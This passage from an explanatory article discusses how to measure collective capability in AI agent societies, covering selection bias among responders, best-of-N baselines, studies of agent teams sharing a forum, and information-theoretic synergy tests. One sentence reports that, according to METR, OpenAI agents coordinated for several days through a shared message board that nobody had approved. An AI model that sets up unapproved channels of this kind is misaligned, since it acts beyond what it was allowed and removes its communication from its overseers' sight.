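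Inviting agents at random reduces the bias more, because it reaches agents that would not have volunteered. Suppose researchers invite 100 agents at random from the invented society, 90 of them weak and 10 strong. If all of them answer, about 15 are right, which matches the true average of 15%. If all the strong agents answer but only half of the weak ones do, 10.5 of the 55 answers are right, or 19%. That is still too high, but much closer to 15% than the volunteers' 52%.

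However, an agent may work harder on a direct invitation than on a post it happens to come across, so the result describes a society whose members receive requests, not one left to itself. Inviting accounts at random could also reach the same owner many times, since many Moltbook accounts share an owner. It would be better to choose owners at random and then invite one agent from each, because agents with the same owner may share a model and instructions.

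Random invitations correct for who answers, but they don't measure what the agents gain from one another. To measure that, researchers could wait until agents have decided to reply, then show the existing comments to only a random half of them. Both halves have gone through the same selection, so any difference in their scores comes from reading the thread. Hiding the thread before agents decide would mix any gain from reading with the thread's effect on who replies. For example, able agents may see no need to reply if a right answer is already visible.

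An outside researcher can't hide comments on Moltbook, so this experiment would need the site's help or a separate forum. It would also need far more replies than the *Superminds Test*, whose 2,158 exam questions drew 111 comments. Detecting a rise from 52% to 60% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 600 replies in each half.

Copying can also inflate the result. If one agent posts the right answer and ten others repeat it, the success rate among replies goes up, but the group has solved nothing that the first agent had not already solved. Researchers can guard against this by removing comments that state an answer or counting only the tasks that no agent solves alone.

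The helpfulness part of the *Superminds Test* comes close to this design. It gave nine models the exam questions with and without the Moltbook threads. Each model is compared with itself, so agent selection can't explain a difference in scores, and on average there was hardly any difference. But the models were not the agents that had written the comments, and the questions were the ones that agents had chosen to answer, so the result may not apply to other agents or other questions.

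Another option is to run the same agents separately. Researchers would give the task to each agent that replied in the thread, have it work alone, and compare the pool's combined results with the thread's. If they drew the pool from the whole society or substituted a different model, the comparison would again mix the effect of discussion with the effect of which agents took part. Each agent would need to start in the state it had before reading the thread, with the same model, instructions and memory. On Moltbook only the owners could arrange that, but researchers who run their own forum could save a copy of every agent before the discussion starts. The pool would also need as many attempts as the thread had, because extra attempts alone can raise the best score.

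If researchers already have a set of replies, they can try to correct it by weighting. Each reply counts for more if it comes from a kind of agent that seldom replies. In the invented example, a weak agent replies 1% of the time, so each of its replies gets a weight of 100, and each reply from a strong agent gets a weight of 2. The weighted success rate is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 100 + 30 \times 2}{9 \times 100 + 50 \times 2} = \frac{150}{1{,}000} = 15\%,$$

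which is the true average.

Weighting works on average, but a single estimate can be far off. Only nine replies came from weak agents, so one more right answer among them raises the estimate by ten points. The 59 weighted replies are about as informative as 11 replies from a random sample. Weighting also requires knowing how likely each kind of agent is to reply, which on Moltbook would mean knowing how many agents of each kind saw the post. It can't account for agents that never reply, because there are no replies to weight.

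An agent's chance of replying can also change over time. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced several abrupt changes in activity on Moltbook to changes in the site's instructions. In early February, agents wrote as many as 2.2 million comments in a day. About a week later, they were writing up to 148,897 posts a day but fewer than 10,000 comments. After a new checklist was introduced on 1 March, daily posts halved. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. Weights calculated one week could therefore be badly wrong the next, and a checklist step about answering questions might have changed the results of the *Superminds Test*.

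Agents elsewhere have coordinated without such a line. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that worked together for several days through a shared message board that nobody had approved.

Higher participation would make a society more useful, but it could also lower the success rate among its replies. If all 1,000 agents in the invented society replied, that rate would fall from 52% to 15%, while the number of right answers would rise from about 31 to 150.

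## Collaboration compared with independent attempts at the same cost

When more agents attempt a task, at least one of them is more likely to succeed, even if none of them reads another's work. If an agent solves a task 20% of the time, the chance that ten independent attempts include at least one success is

$$1 - (1-0.2)^{10} = 1 - 0.107 = 0.893.$$

If ten agents each solve a task 20% of the time, at least one of them will solve it 89% of the time without any cooperation. This assumes that their failures are independent.

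Many comparisons between groups and single agents don't hold cost equal. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites a multi-agent research system that scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on an internal Anthropic test, but used about 3.75 times as many tokens.

Allowing for cost can change the conclusion. In a comparison included in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), coordinated agents found more security flaws in software than separate agents did. But Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, point out that the coordinated agents also used more tokens and searched more widely. In the area that both groups searched, the cost per flaw was about the same. The two groups found few of the same flaws, according to *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*,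 a commentary on LessWrong, so the two methods may complement each other.

### The expected best of several attempts

On many tasks a program can score every attempt, for example by timing a piece of code. Researchers can then run *N* agents separately and keep the highest score, which is best-of-N. A single batch of ten agents gives only one value for the best of ten, and luck affects it a lot. A steadier estimate uses a larger pool of *L* runs and averages the best score over every possible subset of *N* runs. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest as $v_{(1)}, \dots, v_{(L)}$, this average is

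$$\sum_{i=N}^{L} v_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{L}{N}}.$$

The fraction is the share of subsets in which run *i* has the highest score. Suppose five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. They form ten pairs, and the better score is 9 in four pairs, 7 in three, 5 in two and 4 in one. The expected best of two is therefore 7.1, compared with an average of 5.4 for one run.

If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a simpler formula gives the expected best:

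$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } N] = \mu + \sigma a_N.$$

The number $a_N$ is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.564 for two draws, 1.539 for ten and 2.508 for 100. Going from ten agents to 100 therefore adds less than one standard deviation to the expected best result, at ten times the cost.

Getting this gain requires a scorer that can identify a successful attempt. Without one, picking at random from the ten attempts in the earlier example is still right only 20% of the time. A majority vote can sometimes replace a scorer when several agents give the same answer, but it can't choose among ten different computer programs because no two match.

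### Ten agents with and without a shared forum

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that worked alone with agents that shared a forum. The 12 tasks were scored automatically and included writing fast code for graphics processors (GPUs), completing computer-checked proofs and exploiting a flaw in a browser. Each agent ran the open model Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours, or six hours on the browser task. Each task had about 100 solo runs and 10 or 11 teams of ten agents.

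Team members had separate workspaces and a shared forum for notes, with no assigned roles or manager. The researchers recommended posting clear successes and failures with the measured score, but let each agent decide whether to post or read. In this respect the teams resemble an open society, although all their members used the same model and worked on the same task. The researchers started every agent themselves, so the results can't be explained by which agents chose to take part.

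On Graph Node Classification, an agent writes a program that labels the points in a network, and the score runs from 0 to 100. Solo agents averaged 52.1, with a standard deviation of 11.8. The formula predicts that the best of ten would score

$$52.1 + 11.8 \times 1.539 = 70.3.$$

The best of ten independent attempts had a measured score of 69.1. A team's score is also the best result among its ten members, and the average team scored 79.0, which is 26.9 points above the average agent's 52.1. Having ten attempts accounts for 17.0 of those points, and the other 9.9 appear to come from sharing.

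The results for all 12 tasks are below. The units differ from task to task, but higher is always better.

| Task | One agent | Best of 10 agents | One team of 10 | Best of 100 agents | Best of 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabic Gravity Inversion (geophysics) | 9.5 | 21.0 | 22.3 | 33.1 | 34.6 |
| Borden Source Inversion (groundwater pollution) | 49.1 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Graph Node Classification (machine learning) | 52.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
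| Ad Placement Optimization (layout puzzle) | 62.0 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Carleson Formalization (computer-checked proofs) | 3.5 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| MoE Load Balance (sharing work among GPUs) | 0.566 | 0.720 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.820 |
| Active Learning (machine learning) | 0.451 | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| Browser Exploit (cybersecurity) | 3.75 | 4.98 | 5.40 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
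| KDA Chunk Forward (GPU code) | 7.27 | 11.21 | 13.12 | 11.83 | 16.54 |
| Kimi-Linear Decode (GPU code) | 0.724 | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| SwinMLP BF16 (GPU code) | 3.58 | 5.65 | 6.74 | 6.29 | 8.33 |
| Multiscale Cantilever (structural design) | 7.81 | 11.06 | 11.60 | 11.50 | 11.70 |

The average team beat the best of ten solo agents on eight of the 12 tasks. That count is weak evidence by itself, since 12 coin flips give eight or more heads about 19% of the time. But on four tasks (Graph Node Classification, KDA Chunk Forward, SwinMLP and Multiscale Cantilever), the average team's lead was large compared with the variation among teams. The other four wins and all four losses could plausibly be due to chance.

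On two of the tasks, MoE Load Balance and Active Learning, agents received no official score until the end, although they could run their own checks. The average team lost on the first and won only narrowly on the second. This would make sense if sharing works best when agents can tell which results are worth building on.

Wang and colleagues report that with ten agents, teams scored 10% higher on average than independent agents, and with 100 agents, they scored 27% higher. Without the proof task, Carleson Formalization, the differences fall to about 3% and 12%.

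Both groups had the same number of agents and the same time, but team members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as solo agents, depending on the task. Extra computation is unlikely to explain the teams' four clear wins. On three of those tasks, the average team of ten beat the best of 100 solo agents. On the fourth, Graph Node Classification, it beat the best of 50, which scored 76.8.

The forum instructions may have contributed to the gain, since they advised agents to record exact results and check for earlier attempts before each experiment. Solo agents did not get this advice. Giving them the same instructions and a private notebook would separate the effect of good record-keeping from the effect of reading other agents' notes.

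With a budget of 100 agents, the best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 solo agents on ten of the 12 tasks. For Graph Node Classification, where teams have a standard deviation of 8.5, the formula predicts 81.7 for the solo agents and 92.1 for the teams, and the measured figures were 81.5 and 95.1. The teams provide only ten results to choose from, but their average is much higher. Each task had only ten or 11 teams, so the best-of-ten figure is roughly the score of the best team the researchers happened to get.

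The formula can fail badly when scores don't follow a bell curve. On Ad Placement Optimization, it predicts that the best of 100 solo agents would score 106.9 on a scale with a maximum of 100. The actual best score was 77.3. Failed runs had raised the standard deviation without making the good runs any better.

### Longer sessions, larger teams and managers

A single agent could also use the extra resources by working longer. Wang and colleagues tested this on Graph Node Classification, where solo agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. A team of two working for six hours, which uses the same total agent time as one agent working for 12, averaged 57.4. But the better of two agents that never communicated scored 57.6, so sharing did not improve the score for teams of two.

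A collaboration gain above 1 doesn't establish that agents helped each other. Fan and colleagues define this gain as the ratio of a group's performance to the best that one agent can do with the same resources. If the one agent works in a single long session, the team of two has a gain of 57.4 / 52.7 = 1.09, but so do the two agents that never communicated.

The problem disappears if the single agent can restart from scratch and keep its best result, so that the denominator is its best-of-N score. The gain is then 1.00 for the team of two and 79.0 / 69.1 = 1.14 for the team of ten. This gain is still hard to compare across tasks because it depends on the scoring scale. On the proof task, a rise from 12.2 to 23.2 gives a gain of 1.90, although the difference is only about 11 points out of 100.

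Scores did not keep rising with team size. On all four tasks, the average score fell between 64 agents and 100, the largest size tested. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone.

Wang and colleagues suggest that large teams converge on one solution. The forum's design may also have contributed, because in the largest teams its index listed only unread posts and the newest 100 titles. Each task had only one or two runs with 100 agents. On Graph Node Classification, two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score of 100, so the best size may be well above ten on some tasks.

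Some teams had a manager, an agent that assigned work to the other nine, which could not communicate with each other. On the three reported tasks, these teams did worse than both teams without a manager and independent agents. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5. Workers often had to wait for instructions, and findings could spread only through the manager.

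Leaders seldom emerged spontaneously. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five of 707 forum runs. The researchers read one of these runs closely and found that the leader divided the work and settled disagreements, and that its teammates followed its orders. That team finished fourth out of ten.

The benefit of teams also depends on the model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, teams beat independent agents at every budget on only three of eight tasks. The two groups tied on three others, including Graph Node Classification. Independent agents led by about one point on the proof task, and on the browser task they led until both groups reached the maximum. Teammates can add little when an agent is already close to the best possible result.

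### Whether copying counts

Agents in these teams often copy one another. In one team of nine working on the groundwater task, one agent submitted an improved answer and six of the other eight resubmitted it within ten minutes. Copying might seem to explain the teams' advantage, even if they have no real group capability.

Copying another agent's answer does not raise the team's score, because the score already includes that answer. The team gains only when an agent improves the result it copied.

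Park and colleagues give a simple model of how this saves time. Suppose a task needs two improvements, one after the other. Agent A would take one hour for the first and five for the second, while agent B would take four hours and then two. Working separately, each needs six hours. If B can start from A's first improvement, the pair finishes in 1 + 2 = 3 hours. With *k* agents and *m* improvements, and with $X_{ij}$ as the time agent *i* takes for improvement *j*, the finishing times are

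$$T_{\text{apart}} = \min_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} X_{ij}, \qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i X_{ij}.$$

A team that shares its improvements can never take longer to reach a given number of them than the fastest of the same agents working apart. If each improvement takes an agent one hour on average, with random waiting times, five agents that share need two hours on average to reach ten improvements, while the fastest of five agents working apart needs about 6.6 hours.

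The model assumes that agents can recognise an improvement, pass it on at no cost and then try different next steps. If five agents all try the same next step, they work no faster than one. If the task has only one step, communication saves no time.

When agents copy and improve each other's solutions, the gain counts as group capability because it comes from interaction, but this may be a simple form of group capability. A program could stop all the agents every hour and give each the best solution so far, and no agent would need to understand another's reasoning. Comparing a forum team with agents run this way would show how much the messages contribute.

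In some transcripts, agents build on each other's ideas as well as passing on finished solutions. In one of Park and colleagues' experiments, three agents wrote a program to pack irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most other pieces, but its version was slow. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it practical. The third extended the rule to count contact with the rectangle's walls. The team scored 0.945 out of 1, while the best of 60 solo agents scored 0.883.

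That was the best of 20 teams of three, so both groups had 60 agents and three hours. The researchers chose this run for its success, so it shows that agents can combine ideas but not how often they do.

In another experiment, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol worked together for 96 hours to make the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. Their final program combined the work of several agents, including a design that had fallen behind the team's best. It was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best human solution known to the researchers.

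Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, measured how much agents built on one another's work across a whole run. CORAL is a system in which agents share notes, tools and past attempts. Four agents made 596 attempts to speed up a program, and 36% of those attempts started from another agent's version. The attempts that built on another agent's work improved the result 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, and produced 66% of the new records. Some of that advantage may come from agents choosing the most promising versions to build on.

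### Where communication helps and where it harms

Park and colleagues also tested teams on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 puzzle games whose rules players have to work out. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in teams of three and five, 20 times per game, and compared the results with 64 solo runs per game. They wanted a model that still had room to improve, and newer models now do well on these games.

| Agents | Games completed, best of independent agents | Games completed, team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
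|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The figure of 33 is sensitive to small changes in the results. Teams of five completed only four of the games, and on each of two of those, only one of 64 solo runs succeeded. One more solo success on each would have cut the figure to about 21. The result for a game called LP85 is firmer, because none of the 64 solo agents completed it, while teams of five did so in 65% of their runs.

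Teams of five used nearly twice as many tokens as five independent agents, but matching their success rate with independent agents would have taken 4.9 times as many tokens as the team used. On two of the games, Park and colleagues also gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves, and it did worse than a team of five with the same total number of moves.

The average team member improved too, which luck among several attempts can't explain. The benchmark's official score combines how many levels an agent completes with how few moves it needs. Solo agents averaged 3.8% on this measure, while members of a team of five averaged 8.9%, which is about what the best of five independent agents scored.

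Agents that communicated did worse than independent agents until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens. When five agents had to share the number of moves normally given to one, they did worse on both games than a single agent with the same total.

Teams also had no advantage over independent attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. A single agent solved 52.5% of them, two communicating agents solved 60.7%, and at least one of two independent agents solved 62.4%. Agents could run some checks as they worked, but the official score came only at the end, so they couldn't always tell whether a teammate's partial result was good. The comparison favours the independent pair, because they submitted two results and only the better one counted. There were only a few runs, so the gap between the pairs could be due to chance.

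The main results for CORAL compare runs that used unequal resources. Four agents cut a program's running time to 1,103 processor cycles in 596 attempts, while one agent reached 1,350 cycles in 56 attempts. Qu and colleagues therefore also compared four agents that shared their work with the best of four independent agents, and the sharing agents did better on all three tasks tested.

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) raises another objection to comparing four agents with one system. The four agents get about four times the computation and may also submit the best of four final results. One run of EvoTrias, the paper's own system, matched or beat the best of four CORAL agents with 36% of their combined tokens. So sharing may produce better results than separate attempts by the same agents, yet use resources less efficiently than a better-organised single system.

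Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested a wider range of tasks and found gains and losses of similar size. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team design on six benchmarks. The designs were a single agent, agents that never communicated, agents under a coordinator, agents that debated, and a mixture of those last two. The table gives each team's change relative to the single agent's score.

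| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

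The average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, which a single agent can carry out. In one example, a team assigned one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although only the crafting needed a separate agent. The team used its limited budget on messages instead of on the task.

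On the financial tasks, agents that never communicated still improved on a single agent by 57%, so much of the 80.8% gain did not require interaction. On the other benchmarks, the independent agents mostly did badly, but this is not evidence against best-of-N, because Kim and colleagues joined the agents' outputs together without choosing the best one.

The study also reports that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent scores above about 45%. This threshold is at most a rough guide, since debating agents improved on a single agent's 62.9% on the office tasks, while coordinated agents did worse than a single agent on the command-line tasks, where the single agent scored only 34.4%. The statistical model behind the threshold explained about 37% of the variation in performance on data it had not seen.

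Having one agent coordinate the others produced the largest gain on financial analysis, but Wang and colleagues' teams did worse with a manager. This may be because the tasks differ: a coordinator can combine separate findings into a financial report, but a search for the fastest program may go better when every agent can see and build on the latest result.

### A task that defeats voting

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that agents that communicate can solve a task called parity without the enormous number of agents a vote would need. The task is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Changing any digit changes the answer, so agents can't ignore any part of the string.

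Suppose each agent holds one digit of the string 11100100. In the first round, the agents pair up and work out whether each pair of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. The results are even, odd, odd and even. In the second round, the agents combine these results in pairs and get odd and odd. In the third, they combine those and get even for the whole string. Eight digits take three rounds and 1,024 digits take ten, so with *N* agents the time grows as log *N*.

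In the voting version, each agent sees the whole string but can reason for only about log *N* steps before it votes. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues show that the number of voters must then be at least

$$2^{\Omega(N^c)}$$

for some constant *c* above zero. The number of voters therefore grows exponentially in a power of the string's length, while the communicating agents need only *N*.

Best-of-N would not be a useful comparison here because there are only two possible answers. If one agent always answered "even" and another always answered "odd", a scorer that picked the right answer would be solving the task for them.

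The proof depends on the time limit. A single agent that can reason for about *N* steps can solve parity alone, so communication only saves time. In tests with Llama 3.3 70B, the pairwise method was consistently more accurate than majority voting, especially on long strings. But the researchers programmed the agents to combine their results in that order, and agents in an open society would have to work out such an arrangement themselves.

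## Measuring joint structure with information theory

In the parity task, an agent that has every digit except one still has no information about the answer, because the answer depends on all the digits together. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon set out in 1948, can measure how closely a group's behaviour resembles this case. Researchers apply it to a record of what the agents did, so they don't need to run each member alone. The result describes how the agents' actions relate to one another, not how well the group performed.

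### Mutual information and the two coins

The entropy of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. For a variable *Y* that takes the value *y* with probability *p*(*y*), the entropy is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

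$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

The last term is the uncertainty about *Y* that remains once *X* is known. The mutual information is 1 bit if *Y* is a copy of a fair coin flip *X*, and zero if the two are independent.

Now toss two fair coins, and let *Y* record whether they match. Someone who sees only the first coin still has even odds of a match, and so does someone who sees only the second. Someone who sees both knows the answer for certain. In symbols,

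$$I(X_1;Y)=0,\qquad I(X_2;Y)=0,\qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y)=1 \text{ bit}.$$

Synergy is information that several sources together provide about an outcome but none provides alone. In research on agents, the sources are usually the agents' actions.

Some researchers use "synergy" in a different sense. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), for example, uses "budgeted synergy" to mean outperforming the best single agent on the same computing budget. A group can have synergy in one sense without having it in the other.

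### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that two sources give about an outcome into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = U_1 + U_2 + R + S.$$

The unique information $U_1$ comes only from the first source, and $U_2$ only from the second. *R* is the redundant information that both give, and *S* is the synergy. All the information is unique if one agent knows the answer and the other knows nothing, and redundant if both know it.

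Each source's own information is its unique part plus the redundant part, so $I(X_1;Y)=U_1+R$ and $I(X_2;Y)=U_2+R$. That makes three equations with four unknowns, and researchers need a separate rule for one of the parts. Williams and Beer supplied a rule for redundancy. For each possible outcome, they find which source gives less information about it, and then average these smaller amounts over all outcomes:

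$$R = \sum_y p(y)\,\min_i I(Y{=}y;X_i).$$

A simpler rule, called minimum mutual information, sets *R* to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. Under either rule, the synergy follows from the equations:

$$S = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) + R.$$

Both rules can give positive synergy for agents that have never interacted. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails at random and then repeat their own choice in the next round, ignoring each other. Each agent's choice gives 1 bit about the pair of next choices, and the two bits are about different agents, so there should be 2 bits of unique information and no synergy. But because the two amounts are equal, both rules count 1 bit as redundant, and the equation then gives 1 bit of synergy.

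*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that Williams and Beer's rule does not fully capture redundancy, and researchers have since proposed many other rules. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), some of the properties that people want from such a rule are incompatible, so no rule is best for every purpose. The paper also notes that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources, because the number of parts grows so fast with the number of sources. Researchers studying ten agents therefore need shortcuts.

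### Synergy over time

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, applied the decomposition to systems that change over time. One of their examples is a row of zeros and ones that changes randomly at every step but usually keeps the same parity. The parity of one row therefore predicts the parity of the next, although no single digit helps predict anything about the next row.

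They call a feature of the whole system emergent if it helps to predict the system's future in a way that the separate parts do not. A practical test compares the whole with the sum of its parts:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

*V* is a feature of the group, such as its average opinion, and $X_k$ is the state of part *k*. The first term measures how well *V* predicts its own next value, and the sum adds up how well each part on its own predicts that value. Rosas and colleagues proved that a positive Ψ is enough to show emergence in their sense, but a negative Ψ does not rule it out.

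This is because the sum counts redundant information many times. If ten agents all give the same 0.5 bits about the group's next state, the formula subtracts 5 bits, although together they provide only 0.5 bits. In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) add the repeated information back in stages. The first stage adds (*n* − 1) times the information that all *n* parts share, which in this example is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 bits.

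A positive Ψ does not prove that the parts interact, either. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (Liardi, Sas and colleagues, 2025) calculates Ψ for random walkers, points that move along a line in random steps, using their average position as the group feature. For ten walkers that have no effect on one another, the paper's formula gives a Ψ of 0.13 bits between the first step and the second. Ψ is positive because the average position gives more information about its own next value than the ten individual positions do when their separate contributions are added up. Connecting the walkers with springs, which makes them interact, lowered Ψ.

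### A guessing game without communication

Riedl (2025) used these tools in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* to ask whether language-model agents form an integrated group or just a collection. Riedl also led the pooled analysis of 22 studies of human groups.

The agents play a guessing game. Each proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others are playing. After each round, they all learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

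Suppose ten agents must make guesses that add up to 137. If they all use the same strategy, they may each guess 13, for a total of 130, then 14, for a total of 140, and alternate forever. One way to win is for seven to guess 14 and three to guess 13, so agents that receive identical feedback have to act differently. They influence one another only through that feedback, which depends on the total of their guesses.

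In 7,150 preliminary games with groups of three to 15, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. The main experiment had 600 games with ten agents running GPT-4.1. There were 200 games in each of three conditions:

- In the plain condition, agents got the rules and advice to keep guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- In the persona condition, each agent also got a character with a name, a job and a personality.
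- In the theory-of-mind condition, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

### Four tests of joint structure

Riedl records each agent's guess as its difference from an equal share of the target. With ten agents and a target of 137, an equal share is 13.7, so a guess of 15 counts as +1.3. The group signal *V* is the sum of these differences, which is the group's error. Riedl then splits each variable at its median into "high" and "low".

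The first test looks for synergy between pairs of agents. It measures how much the current guesses of agents *i* and *j* reveal about their next guesses, and splits that information into the four parts:

$$I\big(X_{i,t},X_{j,t};\,(X_{i,t+1},X_{j,t+1})\big) = U_i + U_j + R_{ij} + S_{ij}.$$

The group's score is the median of $S_{ij}$ over all 45 pairs. This test needs no group signal, but it can't detect synergy that requires three or more agents.

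The second test is Ψ, with the group's error as *V*. It can detect synergy among any number of agents, but redundancy lowers the score.

The third test takes agents in threes and measures how well their current guesses jointly predict the group's next error:

$$I_3 = I\big((X_{i,t},X_{j,t},X_{k,t});\,V_{t+1}\big).$$

It then subtracts the information given by the best pair among the three:

$$G_3 = I_3 - \max(I_{ij},\,I_{ik},\,I_{jk}).$$

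A high $I_3$ means the agents' actions are closely related to the group's future state. If $G_3$ is also positive, the third agent adds information that no pair provides.

The fourth test does not use information theory. It asks whether agents settle into different habits, by fitting the model

$$x_{i,t} = \beta + u_t + a_i + b_i t + \varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

Here β is the overall average, $u_t$ is a shift that affects all agents in round *t*, $a_i$ is agent *i*'s tendency to guess high or low, $b_i$ is how its guesses drift over the game, and ε is noise. If the model fits clearly better with $a_i$ than without it, some agents tend to guess higher than others. If adding $b_i$ improves the fit again, their guesses also drift at different rates.

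### Two shuffled comparisons

Agents that ignore one another can get positive scores on some of these tests, so a score needs a comparison. One option is to shuffle part of the data and recalculate the score many times. If the real score is higher than the shuffled scores, the patterns that shuffling preserves can't explain the difference.

One of Riedl's shuffles randomly reassigns the ten guesses in each round among the agents. Each round's total stays the same, so the group's error is unchanged, but an agent that always guessed low no longer does. If the real data score higher than the shuffled data, the totals alone can't account for the result, and it must matter which agent made which guess.

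The other shuffle is meant to break alignment in time. The main text describes it as shifting agents' sequences so that each agent keeps its own pattern but the patterns no longer line up. That would rule out separate habits, with no coordination, as the source of the score. The appendix instead describes cutting the game into blocks of two rounds and rearranging the blocks for all agents together. This changes the order of the blocks but keeps the agents' guesses from the same round aligned.

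Unlike shifting, rearranging blocks also disrupts each agent's own habits. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each repeats its last choice 90% of the time. Over a long game, the pairwise test measures 0.53 bits of synergy under the minimum rule. Shifting one agent's sequence leaves this score at 0.53, which correctly indicates no coordination. Rearranging blocks of two lowers it to about 0.14, because half of the steps from one round to the next now join unrelated rounds. The real data would then score higher than the shuffled data even though the agents never interacted.

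Riedl takes two precautions against this. The first is to remove any steady upward or downward trend from each agent's guesses before the analysis, though this would not remove a habit of alternating between high and low guesses, which is common in this game. The second is to compare the agents with simulated ones that follow a fixed halving strategy, and analyse only how the real agents depart from it.

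### Results of the 600 games

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The whole-minus-parts test found synergy in all three, even with trends removed, though the evidence was much weaker in the theory-of-mind condition (p = 0.02) than in the plain condition (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶). The pairwise test ranked the conditions similarly, with significant synergy in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of theory-of-mind groups.

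The triplet test gave the opposite result. $I_3$ was indistinguishable from zero in the plain and persona conditions but clearly positive in the theory-of-mind condition (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Riedl concludes that only the theory-of-mind groups reached stable, goal-directed coordination. Their $G_3$ was around zero, so a third agent added little information beyond the best pair. The agents seem to have coordinated mostly by aligning with the shared feedback, which is closer to redundancy than to synergy.

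Agents had distinct habits in more groups in the persona condition than in the plain one, and in still more groups in the theory-of-mind condition. Which personas a group received made no detectable difference. The theory-of-mind instructions may explain much of the increase in that condition, since they told agents to consider whether others were guessing higher or lower and to adjust their guesses "to complement the group". The experiment shows that a prompt can produce this kind of coordination, but not that agents would develop it without being told to.

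### Few significant games, one strong pooled result

The whole-minus-parts test gives each game a p-value, roughly the share of shuffled versions that score at least as high as the real one. About 3.5% of the games (21 of 600) had a p-value below 0.05. If no game had synergy, about 30 would fall below 0.05 by chance. Yet when Riedl pooled all the p-values, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

The pooling uses Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

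$$F = -2\sum_{r=1}^{600}\ln p_r.$$

If there is no effect in any game, each game contributes 2 on average, for a total of about 1,200. A pooled p-value of 10⁻¹⁶ requires a total of about 1,650.

Many weak results alone can produce such a total. If 100 games each had a p-value of 0.2, none would be significant individually, but Fisher's method would give a pooled p-value of about one in ten million. This is because, with no real effect, the p-values would be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1.

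Something similar probably happened here. With 200 shuffles per game, the smallest p-value above zero is about 0.005. Even if all 21 significant games had that value and the rest followed chance, the total would be about 1,198, which is not evidence of an effect. The excess must come mainly from the other 579 games, whose p-values would have to tend lower than chance predicts without often falling below 0.05. The one exception would be if some games scored higher than all their shuffles and were given a p-value of zero, since a single zero makes the total infinite.

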